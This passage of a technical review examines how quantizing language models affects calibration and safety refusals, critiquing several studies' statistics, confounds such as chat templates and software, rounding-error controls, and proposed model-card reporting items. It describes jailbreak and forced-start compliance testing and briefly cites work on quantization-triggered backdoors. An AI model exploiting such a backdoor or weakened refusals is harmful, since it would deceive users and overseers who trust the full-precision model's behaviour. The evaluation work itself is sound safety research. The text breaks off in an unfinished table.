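Singh and Sajjad (2025), however, concluded in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* that quantization's effect on calibration is "generally minor". They tested 4-bit and 8-bit copies of five models (Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on five datasets that call for one-word answers. They measured adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and averages over the possible answers.

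At 4 bits, calibration tended to improve in Mistral and got worse or stayed the same in the Qwen models. Llama-2-7B got better on some datasets and worse on others. At 8 bits, Llama-2-7B improved throughout, while Phi-2 became erratic. (Singh and Sajjad cite Proskurina and colleagues as showing that GPTQ improves calibration, which is the opposite of what they concluded.)

The 8-bit results suggest that something besides coarse rounding affected the scores. Phi-2's accuracy on film reviews fell by 17% at 8 bits, whereas most changes in the study were between 1% and 4%. An 8-bit copy that loses this much accuracy is not a useful null build, and its calibration scores are weak evidence about the effect of rounding.

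In one case, confidence fell along with accuracy. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's accuracy at recognizing toxic comments fell by 14%, and its average confidence fell by 13%. A build like this gives worse answers but also reports lower confidence, unlike the LLaMA-7B copy on HellaSwag.

Singh and Sajjad present their calibration results as charts without confidence intervals. With ten bins and evenly spread confidences, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured calibration error of about 2.3 points on their 1,838 questions about physical common sense and about 1 point on their 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Differences of that size between a quantized model and its original need a confidence interval before anyone tries to explain them.

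### Rating a shared set of answers

*Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that quantization harms calibration. It compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with two 4-bit copies of each, one quantized with GPTQ and one with bitsandbytes (BNB), on questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. Calibration error was higher after quantization in 41 of 48 comparisons.

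The design keeps a build from scoring worse just because it answers fewer questions correctly. Each model answered the questions up to seven times, and then every model rated the combined pool of answers. The original and the build therefore rated the same answers, with the same share of correct ones.

Zhong and colleagues measured the model's confidence in two ways. First, they asked the model whether an answer was correct and computed P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from its token probabilities. Second, they had the model state its confidence after seeing alternative answers.

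Half of the 48 comparisons use a new measure, the upper bound calibration error (UBCE), which is the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome. UBCE is a poor measure of calibration because overconfidence can improve the score. In the invented example with the Brier scores, the perfectly calibrated original has a UBCE of 0.34, while the build with inflated confidence has a lower, and therefore better, UBCE of 0.30.

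The other half use the Brier score. It rose in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the median increase was only 3.4%. The table shows the changes relative to the original's Brier score, with the range over the two question sets:

| Model | Build | "Yes" probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BNB | +17% to +21% | +2% to +3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | +8% to +24% | +24% to +48% |
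| Mistral-7B | BNB | +2% to +3% | +2% |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −3% to −1% | −1% to 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BNB | +2% to +5% | +1% to +4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | +24% to +36% | +4% to +7% |

The result depends on how confidence is measured. Llama's BNB build got much worse at judging answers by its "yes" probability, but its stated confidence hardly changed. A tester who used only one method could have called the build damaged or intact, depending on the method.

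None of these figures has a confidence interval. As a rough guide, suppose the pool had 1,000 independent answers and the two models' squared errors typically differed by 0.2. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.006, or 2.5% of a Brier score of 0.25. On that assumption, the Mistral results could easily be due to chance, while increases of 20% or more could not. The pool actually contains several answers to each question, so an analysis would have to resample whole questions rather than single answers.

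Another comparison in the paper suggests that the measurements are less stable than this rough guide implies. Zhong and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of six sizes on ARC-Challenge, using stated confidence and UBCE. For the 7B model, UBCE rose by about 24% with GPTQ and 26% with BNB. The main comparison appears to use the same model, questions, kind of confidence and measure, but there the changes were −1.6% and +0.2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its claim that the damage appears at all sizes is also too strong, since UBCE fell in four of the twelve builds, including both builds of the 0.5B model.

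The Qwen BNB results may also mix the effect of quantization with the effect of chat training. The paper lists the chat version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the original, but the BNB copy has no "Instruct" in its name and may come from the base model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models are typically well calibrated and often become less so when developers train them on human preferences.

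The Llama-3.1-8B builds provide the best evidence of a real deterioration. Their Brier scores got worse in all eight comparisons, by at least 17% in five of them, and a loss of answering accuracy can't explain the change. But a higher Brier score can come from worse calibration or from worse separation between right and wrong answers, and the paper doesn't report the two separately.

### Can recalibration undo the damage?

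Zhong and colleagues tried to repair the quantized builds by training 256 "soft tokens" (adjustable inputs placed before the prompt) without changing the weights. Calibration scores improved in 38 of 48 cases. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) cites this work, under the wrong authors' names, as a sign that the distortion is systematic rather than random.

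The results for Mistral don't support that interpretation. Quantization had changed its Brier scores by at most 3%, but the training lowered them by 26% to 44%. Most of the error that the training removed must already have been in the original model. Zhong and colleagues didn't give the original models the same training, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the error came from quantization.

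They also tried temperature scaling on the quantized Mistral. Its Brier scores were 0.249 and 0.251, and its UBCE was 0.499. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a UBCE of 0.5. The fitted temperature had apparently flattened nearly all the confidences to about 50%, so a single temperature didn't really fix the calibration. Without the same fit on the original model, we can't tell whether quantization had distorted the confidences evenly.

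### Confidence in four fields of knowledge

In a study published in April 2026, Cacioli claims that quantization changes the fields in which a model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are right. Cacioli tested 16-bit and Q5_K_M versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in llama.cpp on 3,000 trivia questions, and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

The main measure, the M-ratio, divides a score for how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by a score for how well the model answers the questions. A ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as expected from the model's performance. Cacioli also reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

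| Field | Questions | M-ratio, Q5_K_M | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, Q5_K_M | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 847 | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 956 | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 581 | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 616 | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Of the four fields, Arts ranks last by M-ratio in the quantized build and first in the original. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two versions, though the published ratios give −0.2. Four fields are too few for either correlation to mean much. Arts and History differ by only 0.009 in the quantized build, and swapping their ranks there would change the correlation to +0.4.

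The M-ratio is also unstable because its denominator is small, as Cacioli acknowledges. For Arts, the denominator was 0.56 in the original and 0.89 in the quantized build. This difference is more likely to be due to chance than to rounding making the model much better at arts questions. Cacioli sampled answers from both versions at a temperature of 1 and didn't run either version twice to see how much the ratios vary.

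The paper gives no intervals for the differences between the two versions, but it does for a related training experiment, where the 90% interval for the change in the M-ratio's numerator for Arts runs from −0.50 to +0.12. The quantized build and the original differ by 0.32 on the same quantity, about half the width of that interval.

The four fields rank in the same order by AUROC in both versions, which Cacioli presents as evidence that the underlying signal is stable. The matching order could be partly luck, since three of the 16-bit scores lie within 0.012 of each other and each has a standard error of about 0.02, but none of the four scores changed by clearly more than chance would explain. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would not show whether a build had become uniformly overconfident.

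### Does a change in confidence predict lost refusals?

Kadadekar found no useful relationship between "calibration drift" and danger across 17 combinations of model and format, made up of the 16-bit originals and their AWQ and GPTQ copies. All correlations were below 0.09 in absolute value. These results therefore don't support using a quick calibration test to warn that quantization has damaged a model's refusals.

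This evidence against a link is weaker than it seems. Kadadekar measured drift by summarizing how concentrated the model's probabilities were, without checking whether its answers were right. A build can become less confident and stay just as well calibrated if its accuracy falls by the same amount. The correlations also appear to involve the index of refusal wording rather than the loss of refusals itself.

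Seventeen combinations are also very few. With a measured correlation of 0.09, the 95% interval would run from about −0.41 to +0.55. The actual number may be even smaller, because a p-value that Kadadekar reports for a neighbouring test (0.673 for a correlation of −0.144) fits 11 combinations. There are 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, and with that number the interval would be about −0.54 to +0.65.

Kadadekar also compared the builds labelled as hidden dangers with the others and found no difference in drift (all p-values ≥ 0.788). But the four AWQ and GPTQ builds without that label had also lost many refusals. If the comparison covered only the quantized copies, both groups consisted of damaged builds, and it could hardly have revealed a warning sign.

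A proper test would measure the change in Brier score on ordinary questions and the change in refusals on harmful ones, using the same judge for every build. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 would require about 47 independent builds. Builds of the same model aren't fully independent, so the test would need many different models as well as many formats.

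## Is the rounding the cause, or the chat template, the software or any disturbance of that size?

When a quantized model refuses less often than its original, the rounding may be the cause, but so may a change in the chat format or software. Kaya kept the chat format and software constant and traced two shifts to the exact pattern of the rounding error. Random errors of the same size also changed one model's score by several points, but in an unpredictable direction. The cause of the much larger falls in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds is harder to identify, because those builds ran in different software from their originals.

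### What the model reads besides the request

A chat model reads the user's request along with the chat template's markers and often a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation. Developers use this format when they train models to refuse harmful requests. Without the template, a model may treat the request as text to continue, so it might follow "Write an email that gets my neighbour to send me her bank password" with the email itself. A judge would count that as compliance, even though the weights are the same.

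A few tokens can change compliance more than rounding does. When Kaya supplied two tokens of a compliant reply, the original Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. By the judge's labels, none of the ordinary 4-bit builds of that model produced as large a shift.

Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system prompt, which is easy to overlook, and another program may use a different one or none. To avoid such differences, Kaya sent llama.cpp the same tokens that MLX had received and checked that it processed the right number. With identical tokens, the compliance rates of the 16-bit originals differed between the two programs by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B (*p* = 0.12) and 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B (*p* = 0.66). The choice of program may still have a small effect, but these figures rule out one of 20 points.

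Quantization can also damage a model's handling of the chat format. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) study this in *Quantization Breaks the Format*. According to Kaya, they began the models' replies with compliant text and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

Kaya found a related fault in the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B that comes from the rounded weights, not from the chat template or the code that runs the MXFP4 format. The build sometimes failed to end its turn and went on to invent the user's next message. This happened in 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts, and in none from the original or any other build that Kaya checked. When Kaya stored the rounded weights as ordinary 16-bit numbers, which bypasses the MXFP4 code, the fault still appeared in 8.5% of replies. The difference, 21 replies against 17, could easily be due to chance.

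An invented message can also mislead a judge that reads it as part of the conversation. Some MXFP4 replies contained template markers, so Kaya neutralized the markers before judging.

### Conversions that fail

A quantizer can produce a file that loads and runs but contains a broken model. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B is an extreme case. Kaya checked each build by measuring the probability it gave to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The original gave each token a typical probability of 72%, and the AWQ build about 67%. In the GPTQ build, log-probability fell by 9.3 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), to a typical probability of about 0.006%.

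Kaya made another GPTQ copy with some layers at 6 bits, but it was just as broken, so Kaya excluded GPTQ for this model. The same software produced a working GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which lost only 0.043 nats per token.

The size of the weight errors would not have revealed the failure. In a typical weight matrix, the failed build's error was 11.5% of the size of the weights, compared with 11.1% in the sound Llama copy.

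If a broken build writes gibberish, its safety score depends on the detector. Kaya's judge would label the replies incoherent, which counts as not complying, so the build would look perfectly safe. A keyword detector would find no refusals, so the build would look completely unsafe. A total failure is easy to notice by reading a few replies, but a partial failure that damages only some of them could be mistaken for an ordinary effect of 4-bit rounding.

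### Kadadekar's two changes at once

Since Banterhearts ran the originals in Ollama but the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers, the reported shift in the refusal rate $R$ is the sum of two effects:

$$R^{\text{Transformers}}_{\text{copy}} - R^{\text{Ollama}}_{\text{original}} = \big(R^{\text{Transformers}}_{\text{copy}} - R^{\text{Transformers}}_{\text{original}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{Transformers}}_{\text{original}} - R^{\text{Ollama}}_{\text{original}}\big)$$

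The first bracket is the effect of quantization, and the second is the effect of the software on unchanged weights. Kadadekar reports only their sum, −22.7 points for the AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B.

Banterhearts states that all formats received the same prompts and "prompt templates". The latter term could refer to the chat markers or only to the wording of the test prompts. Ollama normally adds a model's chat markers automatically, but code that uses Transformers has to add them in a separate step. If the code skipped that step, the same prompts would have reached some models with chat markers and others without them.

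The changes in text quality suggest that something of this kind may have happened. Here they are in percentage points, with the change in refusals by text patterns:

| Model | Copy | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | +25.8 | +17.9 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | +27.3 | +18.3 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | +17.7 | +12.1 | −20.9 |
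| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AWQ | −13.7 | −14.8 | −5.4 | −24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPTQ | −13.0 | −11.6 | −2.5 | −47.7 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | +12.6 | −6.2 | −55.5 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a text's wording also appears, in the same order, in a reference text. Rounding a model's weights seems unlikely to raise this score by 27 points, but a change of format could. A model prompted in chat format might add a friendly opening sentence and closing comments to a summary. Without that format, it might write only the summary, which would overlap more with the reference.

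The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B also changed by nearly the same amounts on all three quality measures, and so did the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on BERTScore. Refusals by Llama-3.2-3B fell by nearly the same amount with both methods. The two methods choose their rounded values differently, so this agreement would be a coincidence if the rounding errors were responsible, but it would be expected if the cause was something the copies shared, such as the software.

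This is an inference from the results, and some of the evidence points to real damage. Both copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B ran in Transformers, yet by the judge's labels the AWQ copy refused 75.5% of the harmful prompts and the GPTQ copy 62.3%. That gap is too large to be chance and can't come from the software, so at least one of the copies must behave differently from the original. Much of the damage to the other models could also be real. The copies of Llama-3.2-1B still opened many replies with ordinary refusals, but a chat model can refuse without its template, so these refusals aren't evidence either way.

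### Llama-3.2-3B again

For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya's results are better evidence about rounding than Kadadekar's, because Kaya ran the original and both copies in the same program with the same chat template.

These results don't rule out a real safety loss in Kadadekar's copies, which are different builds with larger groups of weights. But they show that the studies could disagree without AWQ or GPTQ having opposite effects on the same model. Most likely, the software or the prompt format caused part of the fall of 21 to 23 points that Kadadekar reported, and differences between the builds and the test prompts caused the rest.

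Running the original Llama-3.2-3B in Transformers on the same 220 prompts could settle most of this. If it refused about 54% of them, as measured by text patterns, the software would explain the AWQ result, whereas a rate of about 76% would mean the quantized weights explain it. Kadadekar loaded 16-bit originals in Transformers to study their internal states, but those measurements didn't involve generating replies.

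### Making an error of the same size

Even if the rounded weights caused a shift, the reason may be that refusal is so fragile that any disturbance of that size would weaken it. The shift may also depend on the pattern of the errors, in which case another pattern of the same size would have a different effect or none.

Earlier work doesn't settle whether the rounding itself is the cause or whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Kaya, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) found that random noise in a model's internal activity erodes its safety, while Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that random changes to the weights, up to a certain size, leave average safety intact. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared how quantization and artificial errors of equal size affect general performance, and found similar effects in some model families but not in others.

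Kaya made the same comparison for refusals, using the two shifts described earlier: Qwen2.5-3B's rise in compliance after a forced start and Llama-3.2-3B's fall in compliance with jailbreaks. For each weight matrix $W$ that the default 4-bit build rounds, the rounding error is

$$E = \hat{W} - W$$

where $\hat{W}$ contains the rounded weights. Kaya then added altered versions of $E$ to the original weights. The table applies this to the invented group of four weights from the start of the report, whose rounding errors were 0, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.04.

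| Build | How it is made | Weights in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $W$ | −0.80, 0.33, 0.14, 0.04 |
| Check | $W + E$ | −0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0.00 |
| Mirror | $W - E$ | −0.80, 0.36, 0.18, 0.08 |
| Shuffled | $W$ plus the same errors in another order | −0.84, 0.33, 0.11, 0.00 |
| Gaussian | $W$ plus random noise of equal size | −0.78, 0.39, 0.13, 0.04 |
| Half | $W + \tfrac{1}{2}E$ | −0.80, 0.315, 0.12, 0.02 |

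"Equal size" means that the squared errors have the same sum, which Kaya enforced for every row of every matrix. The shuffling is done within groups of 64 weights. All these builds are stored at 16 bits, so they run the same way as the original.

The two check builds test whether the construction works. Before any judging, Kaya required each one to match the real 4-bit build's likelihood to within 0.005 nats per token and to produce the same first token on at least 98% of 200 prompts. Both passed easily.

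Here are the shifts in compliance for all the builds, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The labels come from the judge.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 (2.8 to 9.8) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| Check | +4.8 (1.2 to 8.4) | −10.7 (−14.8 to −7.0) |
| Mirror | −3.0 (−6.0 to 0.0) | +3.7 (−0.2 to 7.8) |
| Three shuffled builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
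| Three Gaussian builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random builds | +0.4 (−2.1 to 2.8) | −1.1 (−4.0 to 1.8) |
| Half the error | +2.7 (−0.5 to 5.9) | −5.8 (−9.2 to −2.2) |
| Twice the error | +10.7 (6.4 to 14.9) | −17.8 (−22.5 to −12.8) |

The check builds reproduce both shifts, so the code that handles 4-bit weights didn't cause them. In the scaled builds of both models, compliance moves further in the same direction as the error grows, and the estimate changes sign when the error does. Unstable labels alone would be unlikely to produce such an orderly pattern. But the scaled builds aren't independent confirmations, because they share one pattern of errors and one set of prompts.

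Half the rounding error made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often (*p* = 0.0022). It reduced the likelihood by only 0.005 nats per token (a rise in perplexity of about 0.5%), so a routine quality check would probably miss it. General damage is also a poor explanation for the shifts, because MXFP4 lost more likelihood than any other sound build of Qwen2.5-3B but didn't shift the model's forced-start compliance.

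### Testing the decision rule

Kaya used a fixed rule to interpret these results. A shift counts as the model's own "lean" if the random builds, on average, move significantly in the same direction as the real build and the mirror doesn't reverse the effect. It counts as specific to the rounding error if the mirror moves significantly the other way, or if the random builds' average shift is compatible with zero but differs significantly from the real shift.

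Both mirror intervals reach zero, so neither result is significant by itself and the verdict depends on the random builds. Their averages are compatible with zero, and the real builds differ from them by +5.8 points (3.0 to 8.7) for Qwen2.5-3B and −9.1 points (−12.3 to −5.9) for Llama-3.2-3B. Under the rule, both shifts count as specific to the rounding error.

The mirror is still useful in combination with the real build. If $S_+$ is the shift with the real error and $S_-$ the shift with its mirror image, the real shift splits into two parts:

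$$S_+ = \underbrace{\frac{S_+ - S_-}{2}}_{\text{changes sign with the error}} + \underbrace{\frac{S_+ + S_-}{2}}_{\text{keeps its sign}}$$

For Qwen2.5-3B, the part of the shift that changes sign when the error is reversed is +4.6 points (2.8 to 6.4), and the other part is +1.6. For Llama-3.2-3B, the parts are −7.0 (−9.1 to −4.9) and −3.3 (−6.6 to 0.0). So most of each shift depends on the direction of the error, but up to a third of Llama's might also occur with the opposite error.

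The shuffled Llama builds raise a similar doubt. They moved by −4.8 points on average, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian builds moved by +2.5. If Kaya had used only shuffled builds, their average would probably have differed significantly from zero, and the rule would have classified Llama's shift as a lean. Llama's classification therefore depends on pooling two kinds of random error that may not be equivalent.

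They could plausibly differ because shuffling preserves the sum of the errors in each group (−0.11 in the example) and keeps large errors in the groups where rounding was coarse. Gaussian noise does neither. With only three builds of each kind, though, the difference could be due to chance.

### Is a rounding error worse than a random one?

Even if a shift depends on the pattern of the error, rounding isn't necessarily more harmful than random noise. Three of the six random Llama builds had intervals that exclude zero. Two shuffled builds complied less often, and one Gaussian build complied 6.5 points more often (2.2 to 10.8). Evidently, a random disturbance of this size can change Llama's refusals too. The average is close to zero because the effects go in both directions.

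Kaya's intervals account for chance in the choice of prompts but not in the random errors, which the bootstrap doesn't redraw. If we treat the real rounding error as a seventh random draw, the variation among the six random builds gives a 95% prediction interval of about −5 to +6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −15 to +13 for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen's real shift is right at the edge of its interval, and Llama's is well inside. Six draws give only a rough idea of the spread, but they don't show that Llama's rounding error was exceptional.

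The selection of cases also makes rounding look worse. Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shifted, so the real builds were likely to stand out. In Qwen3-4B, which showed no shift after a forced start, Kaya ran a smaller set of four controls, and all four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

The rounding error caused both shifts, but another error of the same size might have caused a different shift. A quantized model's change in refusals may therefore be largely an accident of which values happened to round up or down. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that an attacker can also exploit rounding by constructing a model that is harmless at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it.

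All of this evidence comes from one researcher's experiments with two small models, and only the judge labelled the control builds' replies. In the forced-start test, this judge missed about half the harmful replies that Kaya found. If it missed the same share in every build, all the shifts would shrink by the same proportion, but nobody checked whether the judge was equally strict with every control.

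### Other ways of rounding

Comparing different quantizers provides a further test, because they make different errors in the same weights. The last column of this table gives the cosine similarity between each method's error and the default build's error in Llama-3.2-3B, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | Similarity of error in Llama |
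|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 | 1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 | 0.13 |
| GPTQ | Failed | −5.2 | 0.32 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 | 0.07 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 | Not given |

(The AWQ similarity is hard to interpret because the method rescales the weights before rounding.)

These results confirm that the number of bits doesn't determine the shift. AWQ and the default build both use 4.50 bits per weight, but only the default build shifted Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M uses 5.00 bits by Kaya's count, the same as a build of Qwen2.5-3B with groups of 32 weights. The build with groups of 32 complied 4.1 points more often than the original after a forced start, while Q4_K_M showed no significant shift. A build that kept some layers at 6 bits shifted even more, by +8.0 points, so using extra bits this way didn't prevent the shift.

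MXFP4 is harder to explain if only the pattern of the rounding error matters. Its error in Llama-3.2-3B is almost unrelated to the default build's, yet it reduced compliance even more. GPTQ also reduced compliance. This could be a coincidence, or the model could have some tendency to refuse jailbreaks when rounding disturbs it. Any such tendency is probably not strong, since neither AWQ nor Q4_K_M reduced compliance.

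### The refusal direction

Measurements inside the model might show how a rounding error changes refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Suppressing this direction makes a model stop refusing. Quantization could therefore weaken refusals by rotating the direction or by changing how far a given prompt moves the activations along it.

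Quantization hardly rotates the refusal direction. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the original model's refusal direction and that of its 8-bit and AWQ copies. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, the similarity stayed above 0.97, which is an angle of at most 14 degrees. It was no lower in the builds that Kadadekar called hidden dangers (*p* = 0.606). A model can therefore keep its refusal direction almost intact while its measured refusal rate falls by 68 points. This would be easy to explain if a changed prompt format had caused much of the fall, but the high similarity doesn't rule out damage elsewhere in the model.

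Kadadekar also found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons (*p* < 0.000001). However, the ratio was about the same in dangerous builds as in others, so it can't explain why one build loses more refusals than another.

Kaya measured how far Qwen2.5-3B's state after a forced start moved along this direction. It moved 0.36 units away from refusal with half the rounding error, 0.80 with the full error and 2.16 with twice the error. The mirror moved it slightly toward refusal. The rounding error therefore affects the internal state in much the same orderly way as it affects compliance.

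But the position doesn't reliably predict behaviour. One Gaussian build of Qwen2.5-3B moved 0.66 units away from refusal and the MXFP4 build moved 0.61, but neither complied significantly more often. The correlation between the change in position and the change in compliance was −0.44 across 15 builds (not significant, *p* = 0.10) and −0.54 across 14 Llama builds (barely significant, *p* = 0.047). The Llama build with twice the error had the largest fall in compliance, even though its state moved away from refusal.

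Prosvirnin and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their score for how well a model's internal state separates dangerous from harmless prompts. At 8 bits, the score changed by no more than about 0.01 in any of six models. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, but the share of harmful replies also fell, from 20.4% to 18.8%. The score stayed nearly constant in four of the other five models.

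These are all correlations. An intervention would be stronger evidence, and Prosvirnin and colleagues mention one. They used the refusal direction to choose a few layers of a 4-bit model, then restored the original weights in those layers, and the model's behaviour changed noticeably. Kaya's controls alter every quantized matrix at once, so they can't show which layers contain the errors that matter.

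## What must a report state before its numbers can be taken at face value?

A safety report on a quantized model must identify the exact build, describe how it and the original model were run, give the counts behind both refusal rates, and measure the errors in the labels. How much more it needs depends on the claim. A model card, the page that describes a model to its downloaders, only has to describe how one build behaves. A research paper that draws wider conclusions needs stronger evidence, and one that attributes a safety change to rounding needs further experiments.

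### The minimum for a model card

| Item | What to state | Artefact it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Original and build | Hash of each set of weights, quantizer and version, bits per weight, group size, tuning text | Confusing two builds that share a format name |
| Set-up | Program and version, chat template, system prompt, temperature and length limit, for both models | Mistaking a change of software for an effect of rounding |
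| Counts | Number of prompts, both compliance rates, label changes in each direction, and a 95% interval for the shift | Chance in the choice of prompts; a rate too close to 0% or 100% to move |
| Null build | Shift and label changes for an 8-bit build or a second run of the original | Unstable labels |
| Labels | The detector or judge, and its errors on replies from each model that a person has read | Detector errors that differ between the models |
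| Harmless prompts | The same counts for harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful ones | Mistaking general reluctance for better judgement |

(A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if even one weight does.)

Most of the statistics follow from four counts: the number of prompts on which both models complied, only the original complied, only the quantized build complied, and neither complied. With these, a reader can calculate the shift and its interval, run an exact test, and check the shift against their own margin. The two rates alone aren't enough, because in Kaya's forced-start test, Llama-3.2-3B and its default 4-bit build had identical rates even though 104 labels had changed.

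Existing templates are less specific. Kadadekar's reporting card for results from the paper's screening index has six fields that identify a result: model family, base model, quantization format, judge, test sets and types of harm. Two GPTQ copies with different group sizes would have identical entries in all six, and so would the same copy run with and without its chat template. A report can also omit the number of prompts behind a rate. Kadadekar's paper doesn't state how many of its safety prompts measured refusal.

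### A published result as a model card entry

Here is the minimum set for the default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, filled in from Kaya's paper.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at 16 bits; SHA-256 hash begins ededdb073adf |
| Build | mlx-lm 0.32.2, round-to-nearest, groups of 64, 4.50 bits per weight, no tuning text |
| Set-up for both | MLX 0.32.4, Qwen2.5's own chat template and default system prompt, most probable token, at most 128 tokens |
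| Harmful requests, no forced start | 562 requests; original complied with 9 (1.6%), build with 24 (4.3%); 2 labels changed away from compliance and 17 towards it; shift +2.7 points (1.2 to 4.3) |
| Same requests, eight tokens supplied | Original complied with 101 (18.0%), build with 136 (24.2%); 33 labels changed away from compliance and 68 towards it; shift +6.2 points (2.8 to 9.8) |
| 8-bit null build, eight tokens supplied | Shift +0.7 points; 25 labels changed away from compliance and 29 towards it |
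| Labels | Qwen2.5-14B as judge; with eight tokens supplied, it missed about half of the harmful replies that one human reader found, and the reader's labels give a shift of +19.4 points (6.0 to 33.4) |
| Plain harmless requests | 250 requests; original refused 26.0%, build 19.6%; shift −6.4 points (−11.2 to −1.6), not significant after correction |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak style | 210 requests; original refused 8.6%, build 7.6%; shift −1.0 point (−4.8 to +2.9) |

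The report must include the row without a forced start. A reader who saw only the forced-start figures might conclude that the build complies with a quarter of all harmful requests, when it complies with about 4% if nobody supplies the opening of its answer.

Even this entry has gaps. The paper gives a hash for the original model but not for the quantized file, so a user can't confirm that a downloaded copy is the one Kaya tested. It also gives a single judge error rate for both models, although a tester could calculate separate rates from the labels Kaya released. The same entry for Llama-3.2-3B's fall in compliance with jailbreaks couldn't include any information about the judge's errors, because nobody read those replies.

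### What a research claim needs as well

A paper that draws conclusions about 4-bit models in general, or about a method such as AWQ, should state the smallest change that would matter. If it reports no change, it should include an equivalence test that uses this value as the margin. It should also list every comparison the researchers made, including those left out of the results, because a correction for multiple tests has to cover them all.

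The original model's compliance rate on the test prompts should be far enough from 0% and 100% that the test could detect either a rise or a fall after quantization. If a cautious model refuses almost every prompt and the tester can't find more suitable ones, the tester should say that the test could detect only a rise in compliance.

Kaya's paper is a good model for reporting what the researcher decided in advance. Kaya wrote down the confirmatory tests in four instalments over five days, recording each test before collecting its data. The paper lists the later changes to the plan, such as measuring capability by likelihood instead of MMLU, a standard knowledge test. It also lists the planned analyses that it does not report.

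The evidence that the plan came first is weaker. Kaya kept the plan as dated entries in a private code repository and offers the history on request. The repository's owner can alter the dates, so readers have to take them on trust. A public registry would have given the plan an independent date.

A research paper should also release its labels, with one row per prompt and one column per model, so that other researchers can recalculate the intervals, group reworded prompts together or apply a different correction. Tamba recommends reporting, alongside the scores, how often a judge gives different verdicts on the same reply. Readers could calculate this from a second column of verdicts on the same replies.

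For claims about calibration, the researchers should say how they obtained the confidence figures, how many questions they used, how they formed the bins, and how much calibration error chance alone would produce with that many questions. They should also give the Brier score, accuracy and average confidence for both models.

### What it takes to blame the rounding

Proving that rounding caused a shift requires more than the items so far. The researcher must run the original and the build in the same program with the same input tokens. They should also store the rounded weights as ordinary 16-bit numbers and repeat the test, to rule out a fault in the code that handles 4-bit weights. If the shift remains, the rounded weights caused it.

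It takes more to show that rounding is worse than other disturbances of the same size. Suppose a researcher makes $k$ random errors as large as the rounding error and ranks all the builds, including the real one, by the size of their shifts. If rounding is no different from the random errors, the chance that the real build ranks first is

$$P = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Kaya made six random builds for each of the two models with a shift. The real build had the largest shift both times, but each result would occur by chance one time in seven. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 random builds per model.

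All the control builds should get the same judge, and a person should read some replies from each.

### How five studies score

This table compares studies from 2025 and 2026 on the items that most affect how far one can trust their main results.

| Study | Interval for the main changes | Changes in each direction | Null build or rerun | Check on the labels or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
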